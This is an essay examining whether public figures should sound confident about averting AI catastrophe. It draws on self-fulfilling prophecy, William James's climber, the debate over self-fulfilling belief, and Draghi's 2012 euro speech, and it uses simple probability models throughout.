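# Self-fulfilling optimism as a defence of projecting confidence about averting AI catastrophe

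## The argument for sounding confident, and how to test it

Supporters of the defence from self-fulfilling optimism hold that scientists, politicians and company heads should sound confident that humanity can avert an AI catastrophe, because public confidence attracts effort, money and cooperation, which make success more likely. The argument draws on an old observation in philosophy and sociology that a forecast about human affairs can help bring about what it describes.

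In this debate, an AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems kill a large part or all of humanity, or permanently take control of the world from humans. In 2026, people's credences (how likely they think something is, as a number from 0 to 1) vary widely. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. An older study of forecasters, cited by The Irish Times, gave a figure of 0.38 per cent by the end of the century.

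Laid out in steps, the defence runs like this:

1. Whether humanity averts an AI catastrophe depends partly on how much effort people make and how well they cooperate.
2. Effort and cooperation depend partly on whether the public believes that success is possible.
3. Confident statements by public figures strengthen that belief.
4. So confident statements partly make themselves true.
5. So public figures may make such statements even if they privately expect failure, and perhaps they can do so honestly.

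Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (Haggstrom, 2024) describes a scale that Chris Olah, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew for the difficulty of technical alignment, the engineering problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo project and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) to impossible. Effort makes no difference if alignment is trivial or impossible, but anyone who thinks its difficulty may lie somewhere in between should accept that trying harder could help.

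Premises 2 and 3 don't quite fit together. Premise 2 is about believing that success is *possible*, and a listener who gives it one chance in twenty already believes that. But projecting confidence means speaking as if success were *likely*, whatever odds the speaker would give it. The defence therefore needs a stronger second premise, that people try harder the more likely success seems. This is sometimes true, but people also work very hard on long shots when enough is at stake, and they ease off when success seems certain.

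Premises 1 to 4 are claims about cause and effect, but premise 5 is a moral claim. Good effects alone don't establish it. If they did, every useful lie would be acceptable. A defender can admit that the confident speaker misleads people and argue that the stakes excuse it, or say that the speaker misleads nobody because making the statement makes it true. The second reply would remove the moral problem if it worked, but whether it works depends on how much a statement can change the chance of success.

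### Who argues this way

Few people state all five steps, but Jensen Huang comes fairly close. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most large AI systems run on. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes his complaint that doomsday talk is "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". By the same reasoning, hopeful talk would attract investment that makes AI safer. Gizmodo objected that optimism by itself does nothing about the risks. Huang also wanted the same investments to make AI more productive, and a more productive system need not be safer.

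Huang also has a financial reason to sound confident. As Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out, Nvidia can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. He may still be right about investment, but his confidence is weak evidence about the danger, since he would have this reason whatever he thought of it. Listeners who notice this have little reason to change their minds, so Premise 3 is weaker for him than for a speaker with no stake in the answer.

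Tristan Harris, a technology critic who has little else in common with Huang, makes a related point about fatalism. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) told a TED audience that companies race to build ever more powerful AI because many people believe the race is inevitable, and he called this belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who believe that a better path is merely difficult are still free to look for one. His precedents were the nuclear test ban treaty, international restraint over editing the human germ line, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. In each case, he said, people could have called the bad outcome inevitable, but governments acted anyway. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he added that people who face many AI risks at once feel overwhelmed and shut down.

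Harris does not support premise 2, though. He told the TED audience that a good outcome was possible and that it was up to everyone to make it probable, but he did not say it was probable already. He also warned them against wishful thinking. He proposed to counter fatalism with clarity about the danger, because once everyone knows that everyone else finds the present course insane, coordinating on another one becomes rational. If he is right, a speaker can get the cooperation that premise 1 calls for by being frank about how bad things look.

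The philosopher Carissa Véliz applies the idea of self-fulfilling prediction to pessimistic forecasts. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 above one in ten. Véliz (2026) replied in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that predictions can fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. She told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts increases the risk, because frightened people freeze or hand power to undeserving people who promise safety. She would rather describe the future she wants and invite readers to help build it than offer an optimistic forecast. AI Prospects' *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* similarly argues that participants should weigh options and leave the odds to spectators.

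Harris and Véliz give the defence a plausible case that despair does damage, which is a reason to persuade listeners that success is possible. But a speaker who projects confidence is trying to raise listeners' estimate of the chance of success from one in five to nine in ten, and the case provides no evidence that this would do any further good.

### Prophets who bring about what they foretell

The idea that a forecast can make itself come true is much older than AI. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant asked how anyone could know the history of the future in advance, and answered that a prophet can if he himself brings about the events he foretells. His examples were politicians who call the people stubborn and rebellious after governing them in a way that makes them so, and clergymen who foretell the decline of religion while doing what will cause it. The passage opens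 the second part of the book, which McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, counts among Kant's three most important essays on historical progress.

Kant's prophets make their predictions come true by their own actions. They hold office, so the result would be the same even if their listeners disbelieved every word. The nearest modern equivalent is a commitment, in which the speaker undertakes to do something rather than predicting that it will happen. The head of an AI company makes a commitment by saying that the company will not release a system it cannot control, and has the power to keep it. But if the same person says that humanity will avoid catastrophe, other people have to believe the prediction before it can help to make itself true.

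In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how a belief can make itself true, and gave the effect its name. In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, who join it, and within two days the bank has failed. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so the rumour came true because enough depositors believed it. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by what astronomers predict.

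Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", where the new behaviour makes the false belief come true. By "definition of the situation" he meant what people take the facts to be. Someone who correctly foresees the collapse of an unsound bank has made an ordinary prediction, because the belief was true from the start. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating, which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

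Merton also warned that such prophets will cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. An optimist whose side won could do the same, and so could a pessimist who had talked everyone into giving up. We can't tell from the outcome alone which of them understood the situation.

Another of Merton's remarks counts against premise 3. He thought people must abandon the belief that started a vicious circle in order to break it, and he doubted that mass propaganda or educational campaigns could make them do so. He was writing about racial prejudice, which is far more entrenched than most opinions about AI, so the warning applies only in part. But his opening examples all end badly: a bank fails, an anxious student worries instead of studying and fails the examination, and two nations that think war is inevitable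 arm themselves and end up fighting. It is much less obvious that a cheerful rumour could build a bank than that a damaging one could ruin it in two days.

The philosopher Karl Popper called self-fulfilling prophecy the "Oedipus effect" in 1957, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). He also wrote, in *The Myth of the Framework*, "It is our duty to remain optimists". In context, this is a more modest claim than premise 5, which it resembles when quoted alone. In the surrounding text, transcribed in Quote Differ's *David Deutsch Misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework*, Popper explained that he meant the future is open and everyone shares responsibility for it. He concluded that the duty is "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world".

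Popper asks people to act and to refrain from prophesying evil, but he doesn't ask them to predict success. Someone who thinks success has a one-in-five chance, says so, and works for it seems to do what Popper wanted, at least if they don't present failure as inevitable.

### Making it true, and making it likelier

"Self-fulfilling" has a strong sense and a weak one, and the word "partly" in premise 4 blurs the two. In the strong sense, a statement makes itself true, as the rumour about the bank did. In the weak sense, it only makes itself more likely to be true. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "You will recover", and this raises the chance of recovery from 20 to 30 per cent. The doctor has done some good, but the statement is still probably false. Only the strong sense supports the reply that a confident speaker misleads nobody.

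A response curve makes the difference measurable. It is the function that gives the chance of an outcome for each chance that somebody might publicly announce. The simplest is a straight line, which Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses to study how to reward forecasters whose forecasts change the outcome:

chance after the statement = *a* × announced chance + (1 − *a*) × original chance

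The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the announcement moves the outcome towards what was announced. At 0 the announcement has no effect, as with Halley's comet, and at 1 the outcome is whatever the speaker announces. Chan's example of a strong effect is inflation. People who hear a forecast of rising prices buy goods before their money loses value, which drives prices up.

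Suppose the original chance of averting an AI catastrophe is 0.20, a public figure announces 0.90, and *a* is 0.3. The new chance is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.41. The announcement has more than doubled the chance of success, which would be an enormous benefit. But even after counting that effect, the announced figure is 49 percentage points too high, and failure is still more likely than success.

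Choosing a different number doesn't get round this. On a straight line the gain is *a* times the distance between the announced and the original chance, and the overstatement is (1 − *a*) times the same distance. A bolder announcement increases both in proportion. An announced chance that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is a fixed point of the curve, and for any *a* below 1 the overstatement vanishes only where the distance is zero. The one accurate announcement is therefore the original 0.20. Here is what happens to an announcement of 0.90 as the pull gets stronger:

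| Pull of the announcement (*a*) | Chance after the statement | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 70 points |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 63 points |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 49 points |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 35 points |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 7 points |
| 1 | 0.90 | none |

Nobody seems to have measured *a* for AI catastrophe, and 0.3 is only an illustration. The premises give some reason to expect a smaller value, because statements have to change beliefs, beliefs have to change effort, and effort has to change the outcome. If each step passes on half the effect, *a* is 0.125, and the chance rises from 0.20 to about 0.29. That would be the effect of all public talk, of which one speaker supplies a small part.

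The practical case can hold even if *a* is very small. A speech with a pull of just 0.01 would raise the chance of success by 0.7 of a percentage point. If failure would kill eight billion people, that increase would save more than 50 million lives in expectation, ignoring any harm the speech does in other ways, such as making people complacent. But the claim that the speech is honest because it comes true holds only if *a* is close to 1.

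Chan's main result adds a complication, because on this curve a forecaster who cares only about scoring well for accuracy has no reason to sound optimistic. For a forecaster who loses points according to the square of the error and faces no penalty for misreporting, Chan's formula gives zero as the best-scoring announcement when the original chance is 0.20 and *a* is 0.3. Announcing zero lowers the chance of success to 0.14, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Pessimists can make self-fulfilling forecasts just as optimists can, and may gain a reputation for accuracy by doing so, much as Merton feared.

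A straight line is a crude model of how people react, since it implies that every listener takes 0.90 at face value, whoever says it. Chan also considers a curve on which near-certain forecasts pull the outcome back towards even chances. Other curves have several fixed points, as in a run on a currency. The effect of a confident statement depends heavily on which curve applies.

### Four questions for any case

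Whether the defence works therefore depends on the setting, and it can be good practical advice without showing that projecting confidence is honest. Four questions help to judge whether it works in a given setting, whether the speaker is a mountaineer, a central banker or the head of an AI company.

1. Does belief move the outcome? For the comet it doesn't, and for the bank it does. Where it does, the direction matters as well, since confidence can make people relax.

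2. Whose belief does so? It was the depositors' belief that sank the bank, and the student's own belief that spoiled the examination. For AI, Haggstrom separates technical alignment from humanity's ability to agree not to build a dangerous system. The ability to agree consists largely of trust among the competitors, so pessimism about it can fulfil itself. Alignment researchers, he thinks, would mostly carry on even if the prospects looked grim, because the problem is so interesting. A rousing speech to the general public might reach neither the competitors nor the researchers.

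3. How likely is success once the speaker has made the confident statement? In the worked example the figure that counts is 0.41. To judge the speaker by the original 0.20 would ignore the good that the speech did, and to judge by 0.90 would assume that it worked completely.

4. Does the speaker deceive the listener? A listener can come away with a false belief about the world, by accepting 0.90 when the chance is 0.41, or with a false belief about the speaker, who doesn't expect 0.90 either. A useful check is the disclosure test, which asks whether the statement would still have its effect if listeners could see why the speaker made it. A depositor who hears the government guarantee his savings can know perfectly well that it wants to stop a run, and he will still leave his money in the bank. A listener who learns that an expert said 0.90 to keep everyone's spirits up will probably ask for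 the real number.

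## William James's mountain climber: believing in one's own success

The defence from self-fulfilling optimism looks strongest when the person who believes is also the one who has to succeed. The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the best-known case in his essay "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps has got himself stuck where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, hope steadies his feet and he may well land it. If he mistrusts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair, and falls.

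James concluded that the climber should believe what he wants to be true. In the passage, which Lee quotes in *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)*, James concedes that the doubter is right too: "doubt, and you shall again be right, for you shall perish". Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, but the climber survives only if he believes he will succeed.

In James's example, the climber's own belief affects the outcome. He has no audience, so he can mislead only himself.

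### When James allows belief ahead of the evidence

James takes a jab at an opponent, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, by imagining that the climber hesitates because he has just read Clifford's 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief". The essay argued that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Its main example was a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs, talks himself out of his doubts, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held the man guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, and thought he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

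In 1896 James, in *The Will to Believe*, replied that Clifford's rule is too strict for some choices. He called a choice between two hypotheses an option, and he allowed hopes and fears to decide it under four conditions:

1. The option is live, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities.
2. It is forced, meaning that there is no way to stay out of it. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella isn't forced, because you can stay at home.
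3. It is momentous. The chance won't come again, the stake is large, and the decision can't be reversed if it turns out badly. James's example was an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.
4. Evidence can't settle it.

James's reason was that leaving such a question open is also a decision, and it too risks missing the truth. Clifford would rather miss a truth than be fooled, but James saw no proof that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. The climber's choice meets all four conditions, since waiting on the ledge for evidence will kill him as surely as disbelief will.

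This permission is narrower than people often assume. James recommended suspending judgement on nearly all scientific questions, because our hopes don't change the facts of nature and we seldom need to decide quickly. He made an exception for truths that depend on our own actions, though he also extended it to religious faith, where the dependence is much less clear.

Critics called the doctrine wishful thinking. Dickinson Miller, a former student of James's, described it as the will to deceive oneself. Koopman (2017), in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James*, defends James by drawing on the distinction in his psychology between wishing and willing. A person who wishes pictures a definite result that he can't bring about, while a person who wills starts from where he is and works towards something that may or may not be attainable. On Koopman's reading, James was describing how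 people who lack control over the world can still work on themselves. This fits what the climber needs to do, which doesn't require him to be sure of anything.

### What confidence is worth on the ledge

Suppose the leap succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the climber is confident and 30 per cent of the time if he doubts. Confidence doubles his chance of survival, so it would be foolish to talk him out of it. But if being confident means having a credence of 0.9, he still overestimates his chances by 30 percentage points. We'd expect forty out of a hundred such climbers to fall, while their credences imply that only ten will.

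James's remark that believer and doubter are both right also needs correcting. On these figures, climbers who think "I shall land it" are right 60 per cent of the time and those who think "I shall fall" are right 70 per cent of the time, so the doubters predict more accurately even though they die more often.

"Confidence" can mean a feeling of calm, without hesitation and with attention fixed on the far side, or it can mean a high credence in success. Presumably it is the feeling that steadies the climber's feet, and people can often have it without a high credence. A footballer who knows that penalties regularly fail can still strike the ball without hesitating. Similarly, a climber might know that his chance is 0.6 if he jumps cleanly, and resolve to jump cleanly, without believing anything false about his situation.

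Perhaps some people can't manage this, and freeze unless they think success is nearly certain. The inflated credence is worth having for them if they are on a ledge with no other way off. But it may not survive much reflection, because if the climber remembers that he settled on 0.9 to calm his nerves, he has no reason to trust the number. Calm passes the disclosure test much more easily, since he can know why he is breathing slowly and keep doing it.

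The range of beliefs James permits also narrows as the climber learns more. His original climber had no idea of the odds. Once a climber knows that confident climbers succeed 60 per cent of the time, the evidence settles what credence to have, and the fourth condition no longer holds for a credence of 0.9.

### A slower way down

Suppose there is also a slower path round the rock face, which is safe 80 per cent of the time. A climber who believes he has a 90 per cent chance of making the leap will choose it over the path. His real chance is 60 per cent, so his confidence has lowered his chance of getting across safely by 20 percentage points. The doubter, who would have been in serious trouble if the leap were the only way off the ledge, takes the path and has a better chance.

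The table shows the chance of survival for three climbers, each of whom picks the route he thinks is safer. The doubter puts his chance of surviving the leap at 0.3, which is accurate for someone who doubts.

| Ways off the ledge | Doubter | Calm, with a credence of 0.6 | Calm, with a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leap, or a path that is safe 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
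| Leap, or a path that is safe 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Doubt can also harm the climber. In the last row, the doubter takes a mediocre path when he could have steadied himself and leapt. An inflated credence harms the climber when the path's safety is between 0.6 and 0.9, because he then turns down a better route. The calm climber with an accurate credence does at least as well as the others in every row.

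The path also changes the case by James's own standards, because the option is no longer forced. Without a path, suspending judgement about the leap was as deadly as disbelieving in it. Now the climber can walk down without ever deciding whether the leap would succeed.

James seems to have been drawn to this second kind of case. He ended "The Will to Believe" with a passage from the judge James Fitzjames Stephen about travellers on a mountain pass in snow and mist, who glimpse paths that may be deceptive. They will freeze if they stand still and may die if they take the wrong road. Stephen advised them to act for the best, hope for the best, and take what comes, all of which someone could do while giving himself even odds of success.

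AI development looks more like the version of James's example with the path. Exhaustion forces the climber to jump, but nothing comparable forces anyone to build a more capable system by a given date. The hurry comes largely from other developers' decisions, which people can change. Tristan Harris's complaint about fatalism is, in effect, that believing the leap is forced keeps people from looking for the path.

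People disagree about this partly because they disagree about whether there is an alternative to the leap. Someone who expects rival companies and governments to reject any agreement to slow down, or to cheat on it, thinks there is none, as in the climber's case. Others grant that a slowdown is possible but doubt that it is safer, since it would delay any benefits of the technology and might let the least careful developer take the lead.

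Two people who disagree only about the prospects of a slowdown can reach opposite verdicts on projecting confidence. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the climber could find a path, and that the path is safe 80 per cent of the time. A climber with the inflated credence never looks for it, and survives with a chance of 0.6 whatever *p* is. A doubter looks, and survives with a chance of 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which is lower than 0.6 when *p* is below 0.6 and higher when *p* is above it. But a climber who looks for the path first, and calms himself for the leap only if he finds none, survives with a chance of 0.6 + 0.2*p*, which is never worse than either.

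Confidence may also help less with AI than on the ledge. The climber's fear acts directly on his own legs, whereas an engineer's fear might make her give up or might make her test the system again. James would have put much of technical alignment among the questions on which we are, in his words, "recorders, not makers, of the truth". He thought an investigator with no interest in the result was useless, but his ideal investigator was both eager for one answer and equally nervous about being deceived.

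### How much optimism improves performance

The 30-point gain on the ledge is an invented figure, and some evidence suggests that people overestimate such gains. In a series of experiments for *(Too) Optimistic about Optimism*, the psychologists Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore (2015) first asked when people recommend optimism. Participants recommended more of it for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making one, and they expected it to help most when a person's actions strongly influenced the result.

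This advice is sensible and matches the climber who looks for a path before he steels himself. But when the researchers tested the effects of optimism, they found that it made people persist longer without improving their performance as much as participants had expected. In two further experiments, participants still overestimated the link between optimism and performance, even when the researchers had not focused participants' attention on optimism alone.

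These results partly support premise 2 of the defence, that effort depends on belief in success, because optimistic people did try for longer. But trying for longer was only weakly linked to doing better. Laboratory tasks are very different from climbing in the Alps, and even more different from a research programme lasting years, where persistence might matter more. Even so, a speaker who relies on intuition probably overestimates how much good confidence does.

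### Price on over-confidence

The British philosopher H. H. Price devoted one of his Gifford lectures, around 1960, to cases like the climber's. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Gifford Archives) takes its theme from Virgil, who wrote that the crew in a boat race can because they think they can. Price called a belief self-verifying if it makes itself true or more probable, so his term covers both the strong and the weak sense of "self-fulfilling".

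Price's main example is a milder version of James's. A man has to cross a small river on a narrow plank. Whether he believes he will fall in or get across, he will probably be right. Price insisted that the belief is only part of the cause. It may be necessary, but it is never enough, because the plank must also hold and the man must watch where he is going. If he turns his head to admire a passing falcon, he will fall in even if he believes he will get across.

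Price considered the objection that believing in success sometimes leads to failure. A student who is certain of a First stops going to lectures, and an influenza patient who is certain he has recovered gets up too soon and relapses. The same belief therefore seems to be self-fulfilling for some people and self-defeating for others. Price replied that the over-confident man also believes that expecting to succeed is enough to make him succeed. A sensible man crossing a plank expects to get across too, but he rejects that further belief and so keeps his eyes on the plank.

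Price's account explains a good deal, but it doesn't cover the climber with the path. He may know that belief isn't enough, and may prepare for the leap with great care. He goes wrong because his credence that he will make the leap is too high when he compares the leap with the path. A person can therefore be free of over-confidence in Price's sense and still choose the wrong route.

Towards the end of the lecture Price went further and doubted whether belief produced the effect at all. The man at the river may get across by fixing his mind on the thought of arriving safely, without believing it, and be astonished to find himself on the other bank. A learner cyclist who keeps wondering whether he will hit the old lady crossing the road does hit her, without believing he will. Price suggested that attention is what matters. The thought "I can do it" leaves a person free to try and keeps away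 the fear and shame that would disable him.

If that is right, most of the case for overestimating his chances disappears, because the climber can concentrate on landing without taking any view about how likely he is to succeed.

### Whether a self-fulfilling belief can be rational in advance

Suppose, though, that only belief is enough. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could rationally form such a belief before there is any evidence for it. They mostly discuss artificial cases in which believing guarantees success. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016), an eccentric millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. If you believe it, you will have excellent evidence for it, because you know about the offer.

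Paul Grice objected in 1971 that you can't reach a self-fulfilling belief by reasoning from the evidence. Part of the evidence that you will be rich is that you believe you will be, and you can't use that as a reason until you already have the belief. This is known as the bootstrapping objection.

David Velleman answered that Grice had misunderstood what rules about evidence are for. As Antill reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

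1. Rules about evidence exist to help us arrive at true beliefs.
2. You know that if you form the belief that you will be a millionaire, it will be true, and you will then have evidence for it.
3. So forming the belief can't lead you into error.
4. So a rule that exists to help us reach the truth has no reason to forbid it.

The same reasoning permits you to believe that you *won't* be a millionaire, since that belief would also come true. Velleman accepted this, and thought you may expect whichever outcome you want when either belief would be true.

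Antill rejects both positions. Grice's objection assumes that deliberation starts from a fixed set of beliefs and ends with a new one, but here the outcome of the deliberation is part of the evidence. This makes the reasoning circular, because whether you will be rich depends on whether you believe it, and to find out whether you believe it you have to ask whether you will be rich. The evidence therefore doesn't support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgement. Antill objects to Velleman's position on the ground that showing you will acquire a true belief is different from showing that what you believe is true. In his own solution, forming the belief is like making a decision. If what happens depends on your belief, you can decide what will happen on the basis of what would be good, and he concludes that you ought to believe whatever would be best if true.

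The case against comes from Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, who tests the idea on gloomy beliefs. Friedrich rarely has a terrible day at work, and when he does it is almost always because he was convinced in advance that he would. The chance that today will be terrible is 0.05, but it would be 0.99 if he came to believe it. After a terrible day he has to see his therapist, which means cancelling lunch with his touchy in-laws and buying them an expensive gift to make up for it. Marxen argues as follows:

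1. If it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true.
2. If today will probably be terrible, it is rational for Friedrich to cancel the lunch and buy the gift.
3. But it isn't rational for him to do either, because today will very probably be fine.
4. So it isn't rational for him to believe that today will be terrible, even though the belief would almost certainly be true if he formed it.

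Marxen shows what goes wrong if we care only about having accurate beliefs. Friedrich has a 0.99 chance of being right if he embraces the gloomy belief and a 0.96 chance if he rejects it, so if he wanted only to be right, he would embrace it and bring on a terrible day. Chan's forecaster, who scores best by announcing zero, makes the same kind of choice. Marxen argues that rationality guides us towards propositions that are true, not towards beliefs that would be true if we had them.

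A defender could reply that cancelling lunch does become sensible once Friedrich has formed the belief, so step 3 seems right only because we are judging him before then. That is fair, but he has to decide what to believe before he forms the belief. The argument also applies to hopeful beliefs. If someone would succeed only if he believed he would, and he probably won't come to believe it, he shouldn't spend his winnings in advance.

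In a later paper, *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen argues that the permissive view clashes with the basic principle that if it is rational to believe a claim, it is also rational to believe the weaker claim that either it or something else is true. The millionaire example illustrates the tension. Suppose he pays only for the exact belief that you will be rich. If all you believe is that you will be rich or pigs will fly, he pays nothing and you are probably wrong, even though your belief is weaker. In *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Silva (2023) defends the permissive view against this objection and holds that it is rational to form at least some self-fulfilling beliefs without strong evidence.

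Marxen seems right when the question is what to expect, and Antill when a person can settle the matter by deciding. But neither position helps James's climber much. Antill reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, and Marxen is concerned with propositions whose chance rises from below 0.2 to above 0.8 if someone believes them. The climber's confidence raises his chance of success only from 0.3 to 0.6. Even if Velleman and Silva are right, their arguments don't make a credence of 0.9 rational for him. A member of the public also has far less influence on how AI turns out than the climber has on his leap.

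### Choosing a risk for someone else

James defended each person's right over his own beliefs. He refused to follow the scientist's rule where his own stake was large enough to give him "the right to choose my own form of risk". The climber who deceives himself about the leap bears the consequences himself, whereas other people drowned when Clifford's shipowner also believed what he wanted to believe.

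A public figure who projects confidence about AI is closer to the shipowner than to the climber, since the listeners share the danger and haven't agreed to trade accuracy for courage. James's argument doesn't justify the speaker making that trade for them. A speaker who privately expects failure also differs from the shipowner, who at least believed what he told himself.

Price did consider how one person's belief can help another. The man at the plank may cross because his companions smile and beckon from the far bank. But in Price's examples the encouragement is sincere, because the companions think he can do it. In another case, a headmaster believes that a boy called John is capable of winning a university scholarship. He can't convince John of this, but he gets him to sit the examination, reluctantly, and John wins, to his own intense surprise.

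## The euro crisis of 2012: a statement that ended a run

In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), seems to have changed the prospects of a currency, as Price's headmaster changed those of one boy. Investors were dumping Spanish and Italian government bonds because they feared that the euro would break up. Draghi told them that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and that this would be enough. The panic eased, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the programme it set up to keep his promise. This case supports the defence from self-fulfilling optimism more than any other.

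### How a run feeds itself

Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, which works as long as investors will lend at an interest rate the government can afford. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. When investors sell, the price falls and the yield rises, and the government has to offer roughly the new yield on its next bonds. High yields can therefore ruin a government that could have paid its debts comfortably at normal rates. In 2012 investors also feared that Spain or Italy might leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency.

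Suppose an investor can sell her Spanish bond today for €90. If other investors hold theirs, she will get €100 when it matures, but if they rush to sell, she will get only €60. If she thinks the probability of a run is *p*, holding the bond is worth €(100 − 40*p*) on average, which is more than €90 only when *p* is below 0.25. Even if she thinks Spain's finances are sound, she should sell first if she puts the chance of a run above one in four. Her sale then gives the next investor a reason to sell, which is also how Merton's bank failed.

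Now suppose a central bank promises to buy the bond for €95 if there is a run. An investor who is sure of the promise will hold her bond whatever she expects others to do, since €95 is still more than the €90 she would get by selling. If she is unsure of the promise and thinks a run has a 50% chance of happening, holding is still better if she thinks the bank is more than about 57% likely to keep its word. Other investors make the same calculation and keep their bonds. This makes a run less likely, so investors will hold even if they trust the promise less, and the bank may end up buying nothing.

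### What Draghi said, and what he had ready

When Draghi spoke at an investment conference in London on 26 July, Spain and Italy were under "frenzied pressure" from the markets and had wanted the ECB to act for months, according to Reuters' *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (2012). The transcript, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (Draghi, 2012), shows that he began by comparing the euro to a bumblebee, which supposedly shouldn't be able to fly but does. He argued that the euro area was much stronger than people acknowledged. He then said that, within its mandate, the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough."

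The first of these sentences is a commitment and the second is a prediction. Draghi also hinted at what the action might be. He said that part of the extra interest Spain and Italy paid reflected the risk that their debts would be converted to another currency. He added that dealing with this extra interest was the ECB's job to the extent that it kept the bank's monetary policy from working. An attentive investor could conclude that he was thinking of buying bonds and believed he had the legal power to do so.

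But there was no agreed plan. Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan* reports that nobody on the Governing Council, which decides the ECB's policy, knew Draghi would make such a sweeping promise. Reuters called his words a gamble because he was in no position to guarantee them. According to the interview transcript in ForexLive's *EURUSD pops as more Draghi leadership comments come to light* (2014), former US Treasury secretary Tim Geithner said that the gloom of hedge fund managers in London had alarmed Draghi into improvising, and that when the two men met afterwards Draghi "had no plan". HuffPost reports that Geithner also said Draghi had not cleared the statement beforehand.

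Geithner was recalling a conversation from some time before, and he wrongly dated the speech to August. The speech may have been less impromptu than he thought. BloombergQuint's *3 words and 3 trillion* describes Draghi looking down, taking a breath and folding his hands before he delivered the line, and the legal argument that followed sounds prepared. But even if he had rehearsed the line, it couldn't commit the council, which hadn't voted.

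The plan took six weeks to appear. On 2 August Draghi said after a council meeting that the ECB might buy bonds, but gave few details. Kevin Rafferty complained, in *Poof! the magic Draghi*, that the hero of the previous week had vanished in a puff of smoke. On 6 September the council announced the terms of Outright Monetary Transactions, or OMT. The ECB could buy government bonds with up to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance on the amount. If a government defaulted, the ECB would rank equally with private creditors. To benefit, a country first had to enter an agreement with the euro area's rescue funds. Governments disliked this condition, and two years later none had asked for OMT support.

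### How far yields fell

The main measurement comes from Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza's *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (2014). They used daily changes in bond yields from January 2007 to February 2013 to estimate how unusual the changes were on the day of each of the three announcements and the day after. Other news could have moved yields on the same days, so they measured how far 151 kinds of economic data release, such as inflation figures and business surveys, differed from forecasts, and removed the effect of these surprises.

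The table gives what remained, in percentage points. Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.

| Bond | Speech, 26–27 July | Council meeting, 2–3 August | Programme terms, 6–7 September | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2-year | −0.88 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −1.75 |
| Spain, 2-year | −0.99 | −0.88 | −0.21 | −2.09 |
| Italy, 10-year | −0.43 | +0.13 | −0.39 | −0.69 |
| Spain, 10-year | −0.51 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.97 |

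These are very large movements for six trading days. German and French two-year yields barely changed, so a general rise in investor confidence across Europe is an unlikely explanation. Extending the window to five days did not reverse the falls.

About half of the fall in two-year yields came with Draghi's speech on 26 July, when the ECB had no programme, and almost all the rest came in August, when it had only outlined one. Investors who bought Spanish bonds on the day of the speech were betting on what the ECB would do next. By September the market had guessed most of the plan, so the announcement of its terms had less effect on short-dated bonds. The estimates can't separate the effect of Draghi's confidence from the effect of the purchases it led people to expect.

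Ten-year yields suggest that the purchases mattered, since the September terms lowered Spain's more than the speech did. Ten-year yields had risen in August, when investors who had hoped for a finished plan heard only that one might follow. Euromoney's *ECB signals limits to its monetary firepower with new policy blueprint* called the market's response disappointing but noted that short-dated Spanish yields had fallen sharply.

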